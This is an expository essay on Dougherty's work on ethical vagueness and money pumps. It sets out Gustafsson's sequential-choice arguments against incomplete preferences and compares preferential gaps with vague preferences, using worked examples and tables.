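# Tom Dougherty's "Vague Value" and the sequential-choice argument against incomplete preferences

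## What did Dougherty argue in "Vague Value", and what does his money pump show?

Tom Dougherty's *Vague Value* (2013) is about why moral words have borderline cases. It doesn't discuss series of choices or argue that an agent's preferences must be complete. The argument that a series of choices can leave someone with incomplete preferences worse off comes from other philosophers, including Ruth Chang, John Broome, Martin Peterson and above all Johan Gustafsson. Dougherty did write about series of choices in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), but his target there is cyclic preferences, and a person can have incomplete preferences that aren't cyclic.

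### Gaps, indifference and vagueness

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as preferred as the other. Her preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a preferential gap. His example is someone choosing between an apple and an orange who prefers neither but is not indifferent between them.

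A gap looks a lot like indifference from the outside, since in both cases the agent might take either fruit. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If she is indifferent between the apple and the orange, she should prefer the apple plus a penny to the orange. If she has a gap, she may well still have no preference after the penny is added. Let A+ be a slightly better version of A, and let ≻ stand for "is preferred to" and ∼ for indifference. Anyone with A ∼ B and A+ ≻ A ought also to have A+ ≻ B. So someone who prefers A+ to A, but does not prefer A+ to B, cannot be indifferent between A and B.

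The test works just as well with a slightly worse version. Gustafsson calls the worse version a souring and the better one a sweetening, and he includes insensitivity to at least some sourings in his definition of a gap. He has good reason to, because otherwise we could relabel every case of indifference as a gap for an agent with complete preferences, and her choices would not have to change. It would then make no practical difference whether her preferences were complete.

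The same reasoning can be applied to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the legal career were slightly improved, it still would not seem better than the musical one, so the two were not equally good to begin with. Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument, though the version about preferences is older. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented it in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Incommensurability is a relation between the options, whereas a gap is a fact about a person's attitudes, so someone could have a gap without believing that the options are incommensurable.

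A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for others the matter is unsettled even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. Vagueness differs from incommensurability, though some philosophers hold that apparent incommensurability is really vagueness about which option is better. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free.

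### Borderline cases of "permissible"

In Dougherty's main example, you can rescue either your friend or a group of strangers. It is permissible to choose your friend if the strangers are few but not if they are very numerous, and no exact number seems to mark the limit. Saving your friend rather than thirteen strangers might be borderline permissible, in which case "morally permissible" is vague. Dougherty finds the same pattern in smaller matters, such as how many milliseconds of pleasure would make up for a broken little toe. He also allows for vagueness that does not come from a sliding scale. If moral responsibility consists of rationality, self-governance and the capacity to act on moral considerations, a person with only two of these might be borderline responsible.

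He then gives two reasons to distinguish ethical vagueness from incommensurability. First, ethical vagueness can occur where no two values compete. There is arguably no precise point in an embryo's development at which destroying it becomes wrong, and it would be strange to explain this by saying that two values are incommensurable. Second, incommensurability tends to bring vagueness of its own. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are incommensurable in creativity, and imagine a series of Michelangelos, each a little less creative than the one before. Eventually one is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so commensurable with him. No sharp line seems to separate the Michelangelos who are commensurable with Mozart from those who are not, so some of them must be borderline cases of commensurability.

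The embryo example is more secure than the series of Michelangelos, because even a philosopher who rejects incommensurability can accept that the embryo shows not all ethical vagueness is incommensurability. The Michelangelo example depends on Chang's claim that two things can be on a "parity", a fourth way to compare besides better, worse and equal. Dougherty assumes for the sake of argument that she is right, noting that Broome and Ryan Wasserman dispute her case, and does not try to settle the dispute. He also does not say whether a rational agent may have gaps in her preferences, so "Vague Value" is not evidence for either side on completeness.

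### Where the vagueness comes from

Most of the paper is about what could explain the borderline cases. Dougherty considers two explanations, ignorance and language. He leaves out a third, that the world itself is vague, because he found no interesting consequences of it for ethics, not because he thinks it hopeless.

On the epistemic account, there is an exact number of strangers at which saving your friend becomes wrong, but we do not know what it is. Many people find the parallel claim about "bald" incredible, because only our use of the word could fix the line between the bald and the rest, and that use is untidy. Dougherty points out that some moral realists can better defend the claim about "permissible". Suppose "orangutan" refers to a natural kind, a grouping that exists whatever anyone thinks about it. The kind can then fix what the word refers to even where usage is loose, and biologists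 may never find its exact edge. A realist who believes that permissibility is likewise part of the structure of the world can say the same about "permissible". Someone who thinks that moral facts depend on human attitudes or conventions faces much the same difficulty with "permissible" as with "bald".

Either way, the epistemic account has two problems. It implies that some ethical facts are unknowable. Suppose you have promised to be at a restaurant at seven, and there is an exact maximum you must be willing to spend on a taxi to keep your promise. If that maximum were $35.41, no amount of reflection would tell you so. Some philosophers think that a moral fact must be able to guide action, and a fact that nobody can know could not do that.

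The account also makes permissibility depend on tiny differences. If n milliseconds of pleasure are just enough to compensate for the broken toe, it may be permissible to break the toe and give n milliseconds, but wrong to break it and give n − 1. Dougherty finds it plausible that such a small difference between two acts cannot make an important moral difference, and concludes that we may have to care less about permissibility than we do. This looks like the weaker of the two objections, because it shows only that crossing the line between permissible and wrong by a millisecond matters little. Dougherty would need a further premise to show that the distinction matters little for acts far from that line.

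Semantic accounts place the vagueness in thought and language instead. One version, the closest the paper comes to discussing an agent's preferences, appeals to vague attitudes. On David Lewis's theory, something is of value to you if you would desire to desire it given full information and a vivid enough acquaintance with it. If those desires were vague, value would be vague too. Dougherty sees some promise in this idea but does not develop it, partly because the best worked-out theory of vague attitudes, Stephen Schiffer's, is about partial belief rather than desire.

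The more popular version is semantic indecision, which holds that speakers have never settled which of several precise meanings a word has. Dougherty describes three ways this could happen to a moral word.

- A realist can say that several slightly different ethical kinds exist and that the word does not single one out. His biological parallel is Jasmine, a great ape ancestral to today's orangutans. A grouping that includes her may be just as natural as one that leaves her out.
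- A moral word could inherit its vagueness from a descriptive one. Perhaps it is unsettled whether we may destroy a nineteen-week embryo because it is unsettled whether "person" applies to the embryo. Dougherty thinks this explanation is more controversial than it seems. Everyone agrees that moral facts depend on descriptive facts, but it does not follow that the meaning of "permissible" depends on the meaning of "person". Something has to connect them, such as a law or a hypothetical contract that uses the word "person", or the doctrine that moral words are synonyms of descriptive ones.
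- The conventions for "permissible" could themselves give out in some cases, as those for "blue" do.

All three imply that there are many candidate sets of permissible acts, none of which has what Dougherty calls a "special ethical glow".

His doubt about the last explanation is the part of the paper that bears most directly on choice. Suppose you are wondering whether to call a reddish-orange patch red, and somebody convinces you that the conventions for "red" do not settle the matter. You should stop worrying, since you know what the patch looks like and how you may describe it. Now suppose you are wondering whether you may destroy the nineteen-week embryo, and you learn that the conventions for "permissible" do not settle that either. You know the biology and the semantics, and you still have to decide what to do. Dougherty considers the reply that borderline red can cause practical trouble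 too, since someone might order you to bring "the red object" when both objects in front of you are borderline. He answers that this would be frustrating but not perplexing, because you would have received a bad order. The contrast seems right, and it suggests that a theory of how moral words work leaves part of the phenomenon unexplained. But the dilemma is about a single decision, and Dougherty does not ask what happens when one such decision follows another.

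### Jones and the ice cream

*A Deluxe Money Pump* is about intransitive preferences. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. In the standard money pump she starts with a pint of vanilla. A seller, Mr Whippee, offers her strawberry in exchange for the vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for the strawberry, then vanilla for the chocolate. If she follows her preferences each time, she ends up with the vanilla she started with and less money.

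The common reply is that Jones can foresee this and refuse the first offer. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, answered it by making the seller persistent. If Jones refuses an offer, Mr Whippee repeats it, up to three offers in total, so refusing the first no longer guarantees that she keeps what she has. Rabinowicz had her plan by backward induction, settling the last choice first and reasoning back to the present one. She would accept whatever offer came last. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to vanilla minus the fee, while refusing it leads to chocolate minus the fee, so she accepts and pays.

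Dougherty thinks this proof relies on a questionable assumption. Backward induction asks Jones to predict that she will choose rationally at every later point, including points she could reach only by first choosing irrationally. If she has just refused an offer she should have accepted, it is unclear why she should trust herself with the next one. Dougherty does not claim that this objection is decisive, but he looks for a pump that avoids it.

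In his version, Jones starts with one pint of each flavour. Mr Whippee will offer her the same three trades regardless of which ones she accepts: strawberry for her vanilla and a fee, chocolate for her strawberry, and vanilla for her chocolate. In the table, each trade is named after the flavour Jones receives.

| Trades Jones accepts | Vanilla | Strawberry | Chocolate | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
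| Strawberry, chocolate, vanilla | 1 | 1 | 1 | paid |
| Chocolate, vanilla | 2 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Strawberry, chocolate | 0 | 1 | 2 | paid |
| Chocolate only | 1 | 0 | 2 | none |
| Strawberry, vanilla | 1 | 2 | 0 | paid |
| Vanilla only | 2 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Strawberry only | 0 | 2 | 1 | paid |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

When Jones considers the strawberry trade, her other two decisions can go four ways, and each gives a pair of rows that differ only in whether she accepts strawberry. In every pair, accepting leaves her with one more strawberry, one fewer vanilla and a little less money. She prefers strawberry to vanilla plus that money, so she prefers to accept whichever way the other two decisions go, which makes accepting the dominant option. The same comparison works for the chocolate and vanilla trades. Jones therefore accepts all three and ends up with the top row's outcome, which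 is the bottom row's outcome minus the fee.

Jones cannot avoid the loss by foreseeing it, because she can also predict that she will accept chocolate and vanilla later on. Her real choice at the start is therefore between the top two rows, and she prefers the top one. The table also shows that the loss comes from a cycle in her preferences over whole freezers of ice cream, like the one in her preferences over single pints. She prefers accepting everything to accepting only chocolate and vanilla, prefers that to accepting only vanilla, prefers that to accepting nothing, and prefers accepting nothing to accepting everything.

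Dougherty admits that his argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that Jones's preferences are separable, meaning that she ranks the flavours the same way however much ice cream she already has. He imagines Smith, whose preferences run in a circle over single pints but become transitive once she holds at least two. Smith seems irrational as well, but the argument does not apply to her. Dougherty sees no way to extend it and calls this unsatisfying. The second assumption is that the choices are causally independent. If accepting the strawberry trade would cause Jones to accept the other two, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should compare the top row with the bottom row and refuse. He thinks this assumption is fairly safe as long as her choices do not alter her preferences and she chooses only on the basis of them.

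A later money pump reduces the need for dominance reasoning. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) present a series of offers in which every move that backward induction recommends also ends the series. Suppose Jones holds a pint of vanilla, and the seller first offers to go away for a small fee. If she declines, he offers chocolate for the vanilla, and if she declines that, he offers strawberry for the vanilla. She would take the strawberry at the end, so she would take the chocolate before it. But she prefers vanilla minus the fee to chocolate, so she pays the fee at once. The argument does not require her to trust herself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. It also works against Smith, who never holds more than one pint.

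### Why the pump does not reach a preferential gap

Dougherty does not discuss what his pump would do to someone with incomplete preferences, but it is easy to check. Suppose that Jones's preferences among the flavours are incomplete instead of cyclic. Between any two flavours, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent, and this remains true when she must pay the small fee or when the pints are part of a larger stock. With cyclic preferences, she preferred accepting the strawberry trade in each of the four pairs of rows. Now she has no preference either way in any pair, so neither accepting nor refusing dominates, and she cannot use dominance reasoning to choose between them.

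A single gap is enough to defeat the argument. Suppose only strawberry and vanilla form a gap, and her preferences are otherwise transitive. Then she cannot prefer both chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, because she would have to prefer vanilla to strawberry and there would be no gap. So there is at most one of the three trades that she must still accept.

She could still lose money. Her preferences allow her to accept each trade, so she might accept all three and end up in the top row, which she likes less than the bottom one. But unlike the original Jones, she doesn't have to make the losing series of choices. An argument against incomplete preferences has to show either that being permitted to make those choices is bad enough, or that some other series would force her to lose. Gustafsson's money pump for completeness is meant to do the latter.

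### Dougherty's later work on hard choices

Dougherty returned to the practical side of borderline cases in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention* (2016). His example is a noisy party in a neighbourhood with no rule about when music should stop. Noise at 8pm is fine and noise at 3am is wrong, but at half past eleven it may be indeterminate whether the party is permissible. Dougherty objects to picking arbitrarily, as a donkey might between two equal bales of hay, because moral choices affect other people and someone who picks this way has no reason to give to the person who loses out. Tossing a coin seems better, and he suggests this is because everyone can see that the coin is unbiased, while the host may doubt even her own motives. Afterwards, neither full guilt nor a clear conscience seems appropriate, and the neighbours are left somewhere between resenting the party and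 accepting it.

Dougherty thinks that people can sometimes remove the indeterminacy. If the residents agree that parties may run until midnight, they give up their claims against noise before then and take on an obligation to stop at that time. A convention that everyone accepts can do the same without a meeting. The remedy fails if the convention is unjust, or if a minority openly rejects it and has not accepted a procedure, such as majority vote, for settling the matter. It also cannot make it determinately permissible to end the life of a borderline person, because that indeterminacy does not come from claims that the community could waive. Dougherty is concerned here with anguish and ambivalent blame, and he does not discuss agents who lose something through a series of permitted choices.

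Dougherty's later writing on incommensurability is friendlier to vagueness than "Vague Value" was. His handbook chapter, *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, considers two artists, Clare and Dana, where it is vague who is better. Neither is definitely better, and they are not exactly equal, since making Clare slightly more creative would not make her definitely better. He calls this an "attractive" account of how two people can be incommensurable in artistic merit, but grants that Chang and others will dispute it. If the account is correct, he says, the debate about how to reason with incommensurable values is in effect a debate about how to reason with vague ones. He sets that debate aside because its literature is vast and others have surveyed it.

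## How can a series of choices turn incomplete preferences against an agent?

Dougherty leaves open how we should reason with incommensurable values. John Broome's example shows why this is hard when one choice follows another. You can have a career in the army or in the church. Neither career is better, and they are not equally good. You choose the army, which is not a mistake. Later the church offers you a worse post than the one you turned down. This post isn't worse than a career in the army either, so you take it. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but together they leave you with the worse church career when you could have had the better one.

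The same thing can happen with preferences and small sums of money. Suppose Nora has been offered a law post with a $1,000 signing bonus. She has a preferential gap between this post and a post in an orchestra, and the gap would remain if the bonus were $900, although she prefers the larger bonus. A recruiter tells her that he will make two offers. She can first exchange the law post for the orchestra post. If she does, she can then exchange the orchestra post for the law post with the $900 bonus.

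Let A be the law post with $1,000, A− the same post with $900, and B the orchestra post. Nora prefers A to A−, but she has a gap between B and each of them. If she accepts both offers, she goes from A to B to A− and loses $100, although she could have kept A by refusing the first offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and cites Chang for it. Nora knows about both offers from the start. This matters because a recruiter who knew more than she did could take her money without showing that anything was wrong with her preferences.

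### Why the simple pump does not force her to pay

Nora can refuse the second offer and stay with the orchestra, because she does not prefer A− to B. She is then no worse off by her own preferences, because she never preferred A to B. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. In a non-forcing pump, going along is never irrational, but at some step it is not required. The pump with two offers is non-forcing, so it is a poor way for the recruiter to make money. He may end up swapping one post for another and earning nothing.

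A critic of incomplete preferences can reply that the recruiter's profits are irrelevant, since it is bad enough that Nora's preferences allow her to do something plainly foolish. But the critic then has to say which of her two choices was foolish, and neither seems foolish.

Martin Peterson argued in 2007 that it must be permissible for Nora to accept the first offer, assuming that someone with two options on a par may choose either. Gustafsson objects that the argument works only if she is myopic, meaning that she treats each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make. Peterson has in effect taken a permission that applies to a simple choice between two posts and applied it to a choice that also makes a further offer possible.

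An option that is permissible in one choice is not always permissible in another. If Nora is offered all three posts at once, she shouldn't take A−, because she prefers A. But if B were the only alternative, she could reasonably take A−. Similarly, she may take B when the only alternative is A, but it doesn't follow that she may take B when doing so leads to an offer of A−.

### Which choice was the mistake?

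The Effective Altruism Forum post *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions, which could be false. These arguments are therefore not theorems. Gustafsson lists his assumptions, so we can see what each one contributes.

By his definition, a gap survives some souring of at least one option, so he only has to assume that it also survives some souring of the other. His reason is that someone with a gap is perplexed about how the options compare, and this perplexity should not depend on which option is soured. If Nora's gap survives a $100 cut in the law bonus, it should also survive some small fee for joining the orchestra. This seems right for jobs. Gustafsson discusses a possible exception, in which a person cannot compare existing with never existing. The difficulty is that it is hard to imagine a slightly worse version of never existing.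 He sets this case aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that a person could face in some decision.

The Principle of Unexploitability implies that a series of choices is irrational if Nora knowingly pays in it for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson uses the Principle of Rational Decomposition to infer that one of her choices is irrational too. Under this principle, at least one choice in an irrational series must be irrational if the person's beliefs and preferences are not. If this were false, Nora could act irrationally over an afternoon without doing anything irrational at any moment of it. She can only act at particular moments, so a rule that counted the whole afternoon as irrational, but no moment in it, could never require her to stop. Wlodek Rabinowicz disputes the principle with a case of someone undecided between two complete rankings.

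Decision-Tree Separability implies that it was not irrational for Nora to trade B for A−. On this principle, whether an option is rational depends only on the part of the decision that she can still reach. When she makes this trade, she can no longer have A, and she has no preference between A− and B. One might object that she should assume her earlier choice was rational, and that giving up A made sense only if she was going to keep B. Gustafsson does not see why the rationality of her earlier choice should matter to her now, since having given up A is a sunk cost.

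That leaves the choice to exchange A for B. Gustafsson notes that this is also the choice Nora would regret, because she turned down A, which she prefers to the A− she ended up with. He then adds the Principle of Future-Choice Independence, according to which the rationality of a choice can depend on what Nora expects to do later, but not on what she actually does. It follows that exchanging A for B is irrational even if she keeps B. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson had held that the exchange was permissible if she kept B and irrational only if she went on to A−. He now rejects that view because it makes the rationality of the exchange depend on what she does later.

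Nora does not prefer the law post to the orchestra post, yet she must turn the orchestra down because the recruiter will later make her an offer that she is free to decline. This surprising conclusion gives us some reason to doubt one of the premises, and Decision-Tree Separability is the most open to doubt. Under a choice rule that takes past options into account, Nora would refuse A− once she had turned down A, and there would be nothing wrong with joining the orchestra.

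### The pump that makes her pay

Gustafsson turns his conclusion into a rule, which he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose Nora can either take an option now or move on to a choice between a soured version of it and something she doesn't prefer to the soured version. Under the rule, she should take the option now. Gustafsson also gives a more direct argument for the rule, though he considers it slightly less conclusive. He argues that if Nora moves on, she can't get anything she prefers to the option in hand, and she might end up with something she likes less.

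If she follows the rule, the recruiter's two offers are harmless, because she keeps A. Precaution doesn't help in every non-forcing pump. In one that Gustafsson takes from Peter Hammond, whichever career she first leans towards, she is then offered a soured version of the other. She can still decline that offer, so she doesn't have to lose anything. To get a forcing pump, Gustafsson has to find a series in which precaution itself leads her to a loss.

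He does this with four offers. Nora again begins with the law post and its $1,000 bonus, and accepting any offer ends the series. None of the changes in money shown in the table gives her a preference between law and the orchestra.

| Offer | If Nora accepts | If Nora refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law with a $900 bonus | She goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Law with an $800 bonus | She goes on to offer 3 |
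| 3 | Orchestra, with no fee | She goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | Orchestra, with a $100 joining fee | She keeps law with the $1,000 bonus |

We can work backwards from offer 4. Nora has a gap between the orchestra with a fee and the law post with $1,000, so she might choose either. At offer 3 she can have the orchestra with no fee. If she refuses, she might end up in the orchestra with a fee, which is worse. The best she could get is the law post with $1,000, which she does not prefer to the orchestra with no fee. Precaution therefore requires her to accept offer 3.

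She can predict this at offer 2, so she knows that refusing that offer would put her in the orchestra, while accepting it would give her the law post with $800. She has a gap between these outcomes, so she might choose either. At offer 1 she can have the law post with $900. If she refuses, she might end up with the same post and only $800, or in the orchestra, which she does not prefer to the law post with $900. Under Precaution, she should therefore accept. She pays $100, although she could have kept the law post and the full bonus by refusing all four offers.

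Gustafsson faults Nora's preferences rather than her choice at offer 1. In a money-pump argument, choosing to pay can be rational given the agent's preferences. If the gap remains despite many small payments, the recruiter can add earlier rounds, and Nora would pay a large sum at the start to make him go away.

Gustafsson also answers Dougherty's worry that we cannot expect someone to choose rationally after she has chosen irrationally. Suppose Nora could reach all four offers without an irrational choice. She would still trust her own rationality, and precaution would make it irrational to refuse offer 3, so she could not rationally reach offer 4. Suppose instead that she could rationally reach offers 2 and 3. She would accept offer 3, and might therefore accept or refuse offer 2, which makes it irrational to refuse offer 1. So she could not rationally reach offer 3 either. Finally, suppose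 she could rationally reach offer 2. She would have to accept it and get $800, though offer 1 would have given her $900. It is therefore irrational to refuse offer 1, and the argument never relies on what she would do after an irrational choice.

### Can Nora just say no?

The pump depends on precaution. One could reply that Nora can refuse all four offers and keep the law post with $1,000. She doesn't prefer any of the other outcomes to that one. Precaution rules out refusing every offer because she might accept the orchestra with a fee at the end, but whether she accepts it is up to her.

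Suppose that whenever Nora has a gap between two options, she keeps what she has, and that she knows this about herself. She is certain that she would refuse offer 4. If she refuses the earlier offers too, she will be $100 better off than if she pays at offer 1. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain to follow a tie-breaking rule. He replies that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do, so her certainty cannot undermine it. He suspects that the objection seems strong because we think it would be irrational for her to abandon her rule, and that thought conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

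This answer doesn't seem sufficient. The objection requires only that Nora knows she will keep her rule, not that abandoning it would be irrational. If she knows this, offer 4 is no danger to her. The direct argument for precaution is then much weaker, since it depends on her later choice being a risk. Gustafsson can still derive precaution from his other principles, but we could equally take Nora's case as evidence that one of those principles is false.

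Another objection is that completeness is too demanding, because nobody has an opinion about every pair of options. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options in one's mind if one compares them. A calculator stores a method for adding numbers rather than the sum of every pair, and a person with complete preferences likewise needs only a method for ranking options. This reply covers options that Nora has never thought about, but not the law post and the orchestra, which she has compared without arriving at a ranking.

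### Can it be rational to lose the money?

One can also accept that Nora might lose $100 but deny that this makes her less rational. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* defends this reply by comparing two situations.

In the first situation, Nora chooses between law with $1,000 and the orchestra. She takes the orchestra, and can then exchange it for law with $900. In the second, she chooses between law with $900 and the orchestra with a $100 bonus. She takes the law post, and can then exchange it for the orchestra with no bonus. If it is less rational to end up with something worse than she could have had, she should stay in the orchestra in the first situation and stay in law in the second. But her last choice in both situations is between law with $900 and the orchestra with no bonus. If only the posts still on offer matter, her reasons cannot favor the orchestra in the first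 situation and law in the second.

The argument assumes that one series of choices can be less rational than another only if the choices within them differ in rationality. It does not assume any particular view of why the posts seem incomparable, or even that it is fully rational to choose either of them. We could avoid the conclusion by denying the assumption about series, and saying that Nora's last choice is fine by itself but irrational as the end of a series. But she would then have two conflicting verdicts on the same act. The verdict on the series has no practical force unless it sometimes affects what she should do, and if it does, something other than the available posts matters after all.

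"Vague Value" argues that Nora would commit the sunk cost fallacy if she let the posts she has already turned down affect her choice. In its example, taken from David Ramsey Steele, Hillary has paid for the first half of a canal. If finishing the canal isn't worth the remaining cost, the money she has already spent gives her no reason to finish it. In the same way, having turned down a $1,000 bonus gives Nora no reason to turn down $900 now.

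The two cases differ slightly, however. Hillary makes herself worse off if she finishes the canal because of what she has spent. If Nora stays in the orchestra because she remembers the $1,000, she avoids ending up with something worse than she could have had, without giving up anything she prefers. *Seeming Incomparability* grants this difference but holds that it only permits Nora to let her past choices break the deadlock, just as she may toss a coin, and that she is no less rational if she ignores them.

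The final argument for this reply treats Nora at the two offers as if she were two people. Suppose two parents are choosing a career for their child and have exactly the same preferences about it. One parent picks law or the orchestra. The other decides whether to keep that choice or switch to a slightly worse version of the alternative. Whatever one parent does, the other cannot get a result they prefer by choosing differently. So neither parent is irrational, even if the child ends up with the $900 bonus when $1,000 was available. Likewise, in a prisoner's dilemma, two people can each choose rationally and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. On this argument, Nora's case differs only in that one person makes both choices.

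That difference may be more important than the argument allows. In a prisoner's dilemma the players want different things, which explains why they fail to cooperate. The parents want the same thing, and they could have agreed on a plan beforehand. If they hadn't bothered, we would probably think they had handled the decision badly, even if we could not say which of them was to blame. Nora doesn't even need anyone else's agreement. It is easier to excuse her if rationality applies only to single choices. Rabinowicz similarly suggested, when discussing cyclic preferences, that the rationality of actions is a local requirement and not a global one.

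If the reply is right, Gustafsson loses the premise that the losing series is irrational, which he needs in order to blame Nora for exchanging A for B. His direct argument for precaution would remain, since it requires only that she should not risk a loss with no chance of a gain. So someone who thinks Nora may rationally lose the $100 in the two-offer pump still has to explain why she need not pay at the first of the four offers.

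## Does it matter whether value is vague or incomplete?

In the last section's pumps, we assumed that Nora has a preferential gap between the law post and the orchestra. But perhaps she either prefers one post or is indifferent between them, and it is indeterminate which of these attitudes she has. Her preferences would then be complete but vague. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, distinguishes this from a gap because someone with a vague preference does have an attitude towards the two options, though it is indeterminate which. He adds that it can also be indeterminate whether a person has a gap.

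Philosophers often reason about vagueness using sharpenings, which are admissible ways of making a vague term precise. One sharpening of "bald" might draw the line at 5,000 hairs and another at 5,001. On this theory, called supervaluationism, a statement is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, and unsettled if it is true on some and false on others. So it is determinately true that a borderline man is either bald or not bald, although neither half of that statement is determinately true. Supervaluationism has critics, but most of the philosophers in this debate use it.

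A sharpening of Nora's preferences is a complete and transitive ranking of her three options: A (law with a $1,000 bonus), A− (law with $900) and B (the orchestra). Every sharpening puts A above A−, because she clearly prefers the larger bonus. Two of them, from best to worst, are:

- B, A, A−
- A, A−, B

Rabinowicz uses the same two orderings for Michelangelo, Mozart and a Mozart who lived a little longer and wrote another Requiem.

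### At least one step is wrong

In the two-offer pump, Nora goes from A to B and then from B to A−. If she ranks the orchestra above both law posts, joining it follows her preferences and returning to law goes against them. If she ranks both law posts above the orchestra, joining the orchestra is the mistake and returning to law is fine. On both rankings, she ends up with A−, which she likes less than A.

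On every sharpening, at least one step went against her preferences. Suppose that on some sharpening neither did. Then she does not prefer A to B, and since the ranking is complete, she likes B at least as much as A. Similarly, she likes A− at least as much as B. By transitivity, she likes A− at least as much as A. But this is impossible, because she prefers A to A− on every sharpening. So it is determinate that at least one step went against her preferences, even if it is unsettled which.

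The proof does not work if Nora has a gap in her preferences, because she could then fail to prefer A to B without finding B at least as preferred as A. She can then take both steps without going against any of her preferences.

Broome (2022), in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, gives the same proof for value. His example is Sartre's student, who can stay in wartime France with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. On the first day he could leave by a fairly safe route, but he stays. On the second day he leaves by a more dangerous route, the only one open. Broome argues that if the options are vague in value, the student has determinately done something wrong.

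He also looks for an explanation of the mistake that would work if the options were incommensurable, but finds none satisfactory. The student's intention to stay might persist overnight, but he may reconsider it. He might commit himself to his mother and so give himself a new reason to stay, as Chang suggests people can, but he might also drift into staying. Rabinowicz proposes that the student may prefer either option as long as his preferences do not form a cycle. Broome replies that the student could change his preference between the two days, and that changing one's mind after thinking again is not irrational.

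The last reply also limits what the proof shows about Nora. If her preferences change between the two offers, each step might follow the preferences she had at the time. The proof about value does not have this limitation, because the value of the two posts need not change when her preferences do.

### Does this help Nora choose?

Knowing that one of the steps is wrong may not help Nora. When the recruiter makes the second offer, she has already joined the orchestra, and it is unsettled whether returning to law would be a mistake. If she avoids only what is determinately wrong, she may take both steps and lose $100, just as she may if she has a gap.

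Luke Elson has argued, in unpublished work that Broome discusses, that Nora should now stay in the orchestra. He reasons that she ought not to take both steps and has already taken the first, so she ought not to take the second. Broome thinks this is a mistake. Suppose Nora clearly preferred law to the orchestra at either bonus, but foolishly joined the orchestra anyway. Here too, she ought not to have taken both steps. Yet once she is in the orchestra, she should obviously go back to law and take the $900. So a requirement that applied before her first choice may no longer apply after it.

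Counting mistakes would not help her decide. If she returns to law, she makes exactly one mistake on each ranking. If she stays in the orchestra, she makes none on the ranking that puts the orchestra first, but two on the other, because she should neither have joined nor have stayed.

Broome thinks vagueness gives her some guidance, because permissibility can come in degrees. Any sharpening that ranks the orchestra above law with $1,000 also ranks it above law with $900, and others may rank it above law with $900 but not above law with $1,000. So she has somewhat more reason to favour the orchestra at the second offer than at the first. If value is incomplete instead, she has no such reason, because the orchestra stands in the same relation to both law posts. But a $100 difference in a bonus would probably affect few sharpenings, so the guidance from vagueness is weak. Broome himself concludes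 that her first choice need not constrain her second. Whether value is vague or incomplete therefore makes little difference to someone already at the second offer.

It is much larger in Gustafsson's four-offer pump, where precaution requires Nora to take law with $900 at once if she has a gap. We can work through the same offers on the two rankings:

| Ranking | Offer 1: law, $900 | Offer 2: law, $800 | Offer 3: orchestra | Result |
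|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra first | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Orchestra, no fee |
| Law first | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Law, $1,000 |

On the second ranking she also refuses the fourth offer. On both rankings, and on any other sharpening, she should refuse the first offer. Someone with a complete and transitive ranking who plans by backward induction gets an outcome she likes at least as much as any other she can reach. Law with $900 is never such an outcome, because she can reach law with $1,000. So if her preferences are vague rather than incomplete, she determinately should not pay.

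This assumes that Nora can count on following the same ranking throughout. If she might act on the law-first ranking now and the orchestra-first ranking later, she could refuse the first offer and end up in the orchestra when she would rather have had the $900. Her preferences can be vague without exposing her to this pump, but only if she resolves the vagueness the same way each time.

### Gustafsson's argument about transitivity

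Gustafsson argued in 2016 that a different money pump, the one used to argue for transitivity, works if preferences may be vague but must be complete, and fails if they may be incomplete. Incompleteness therefore protects the agent in this case, although it has looked more dangerous than vagueness so far.

His argument uses lotteries with three possible outcomes, a, b and c. The lottery [a, b, c] gives a in the first state of the world, b in the second and c in the third. Suppose a person is indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, but not between a and c, so her preferences are not transitive. Suppose also that she must prefer one of a and c to the other, but it is unsettled which.

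| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [a, b, c] | a | b | c |
| [c, a, b] | c | a | b |
| [b, c, a] | b | c | a |

On the sharpening where she prefers c to a, [c, a, b] dominates [a, b, c] because she prefers its outcome in the first state and is indifferent in the other two. On the sharpening where she prefers a to c, [b, c, a] dominates [a, b, c] because she prefers its outcome in the third state and is indifferent in the other two. So it is determinate that she prefers some other lottery to [a, b, c], though it is unsettled which one.

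The same is true of the other two lotteries. Her preferences among the three form a cycle on each of the two sharpenings, but in opposite directions. Whichever lottery she holds, there is determinately another that she would pay a little to have instead, which is the kind of preference a money pump can exploit.

Now suppose she has a gap between a and c. When she compares [a, b, c] with [c, a, b], she has no ranking of the outcomes in the first state, so neither lottery dominates. When she compares [a, b, c] with [b, c, a], the same thing happens in the third state. Dominance no longer gives her a cycle, and the argument against her intransitive preferences fails.

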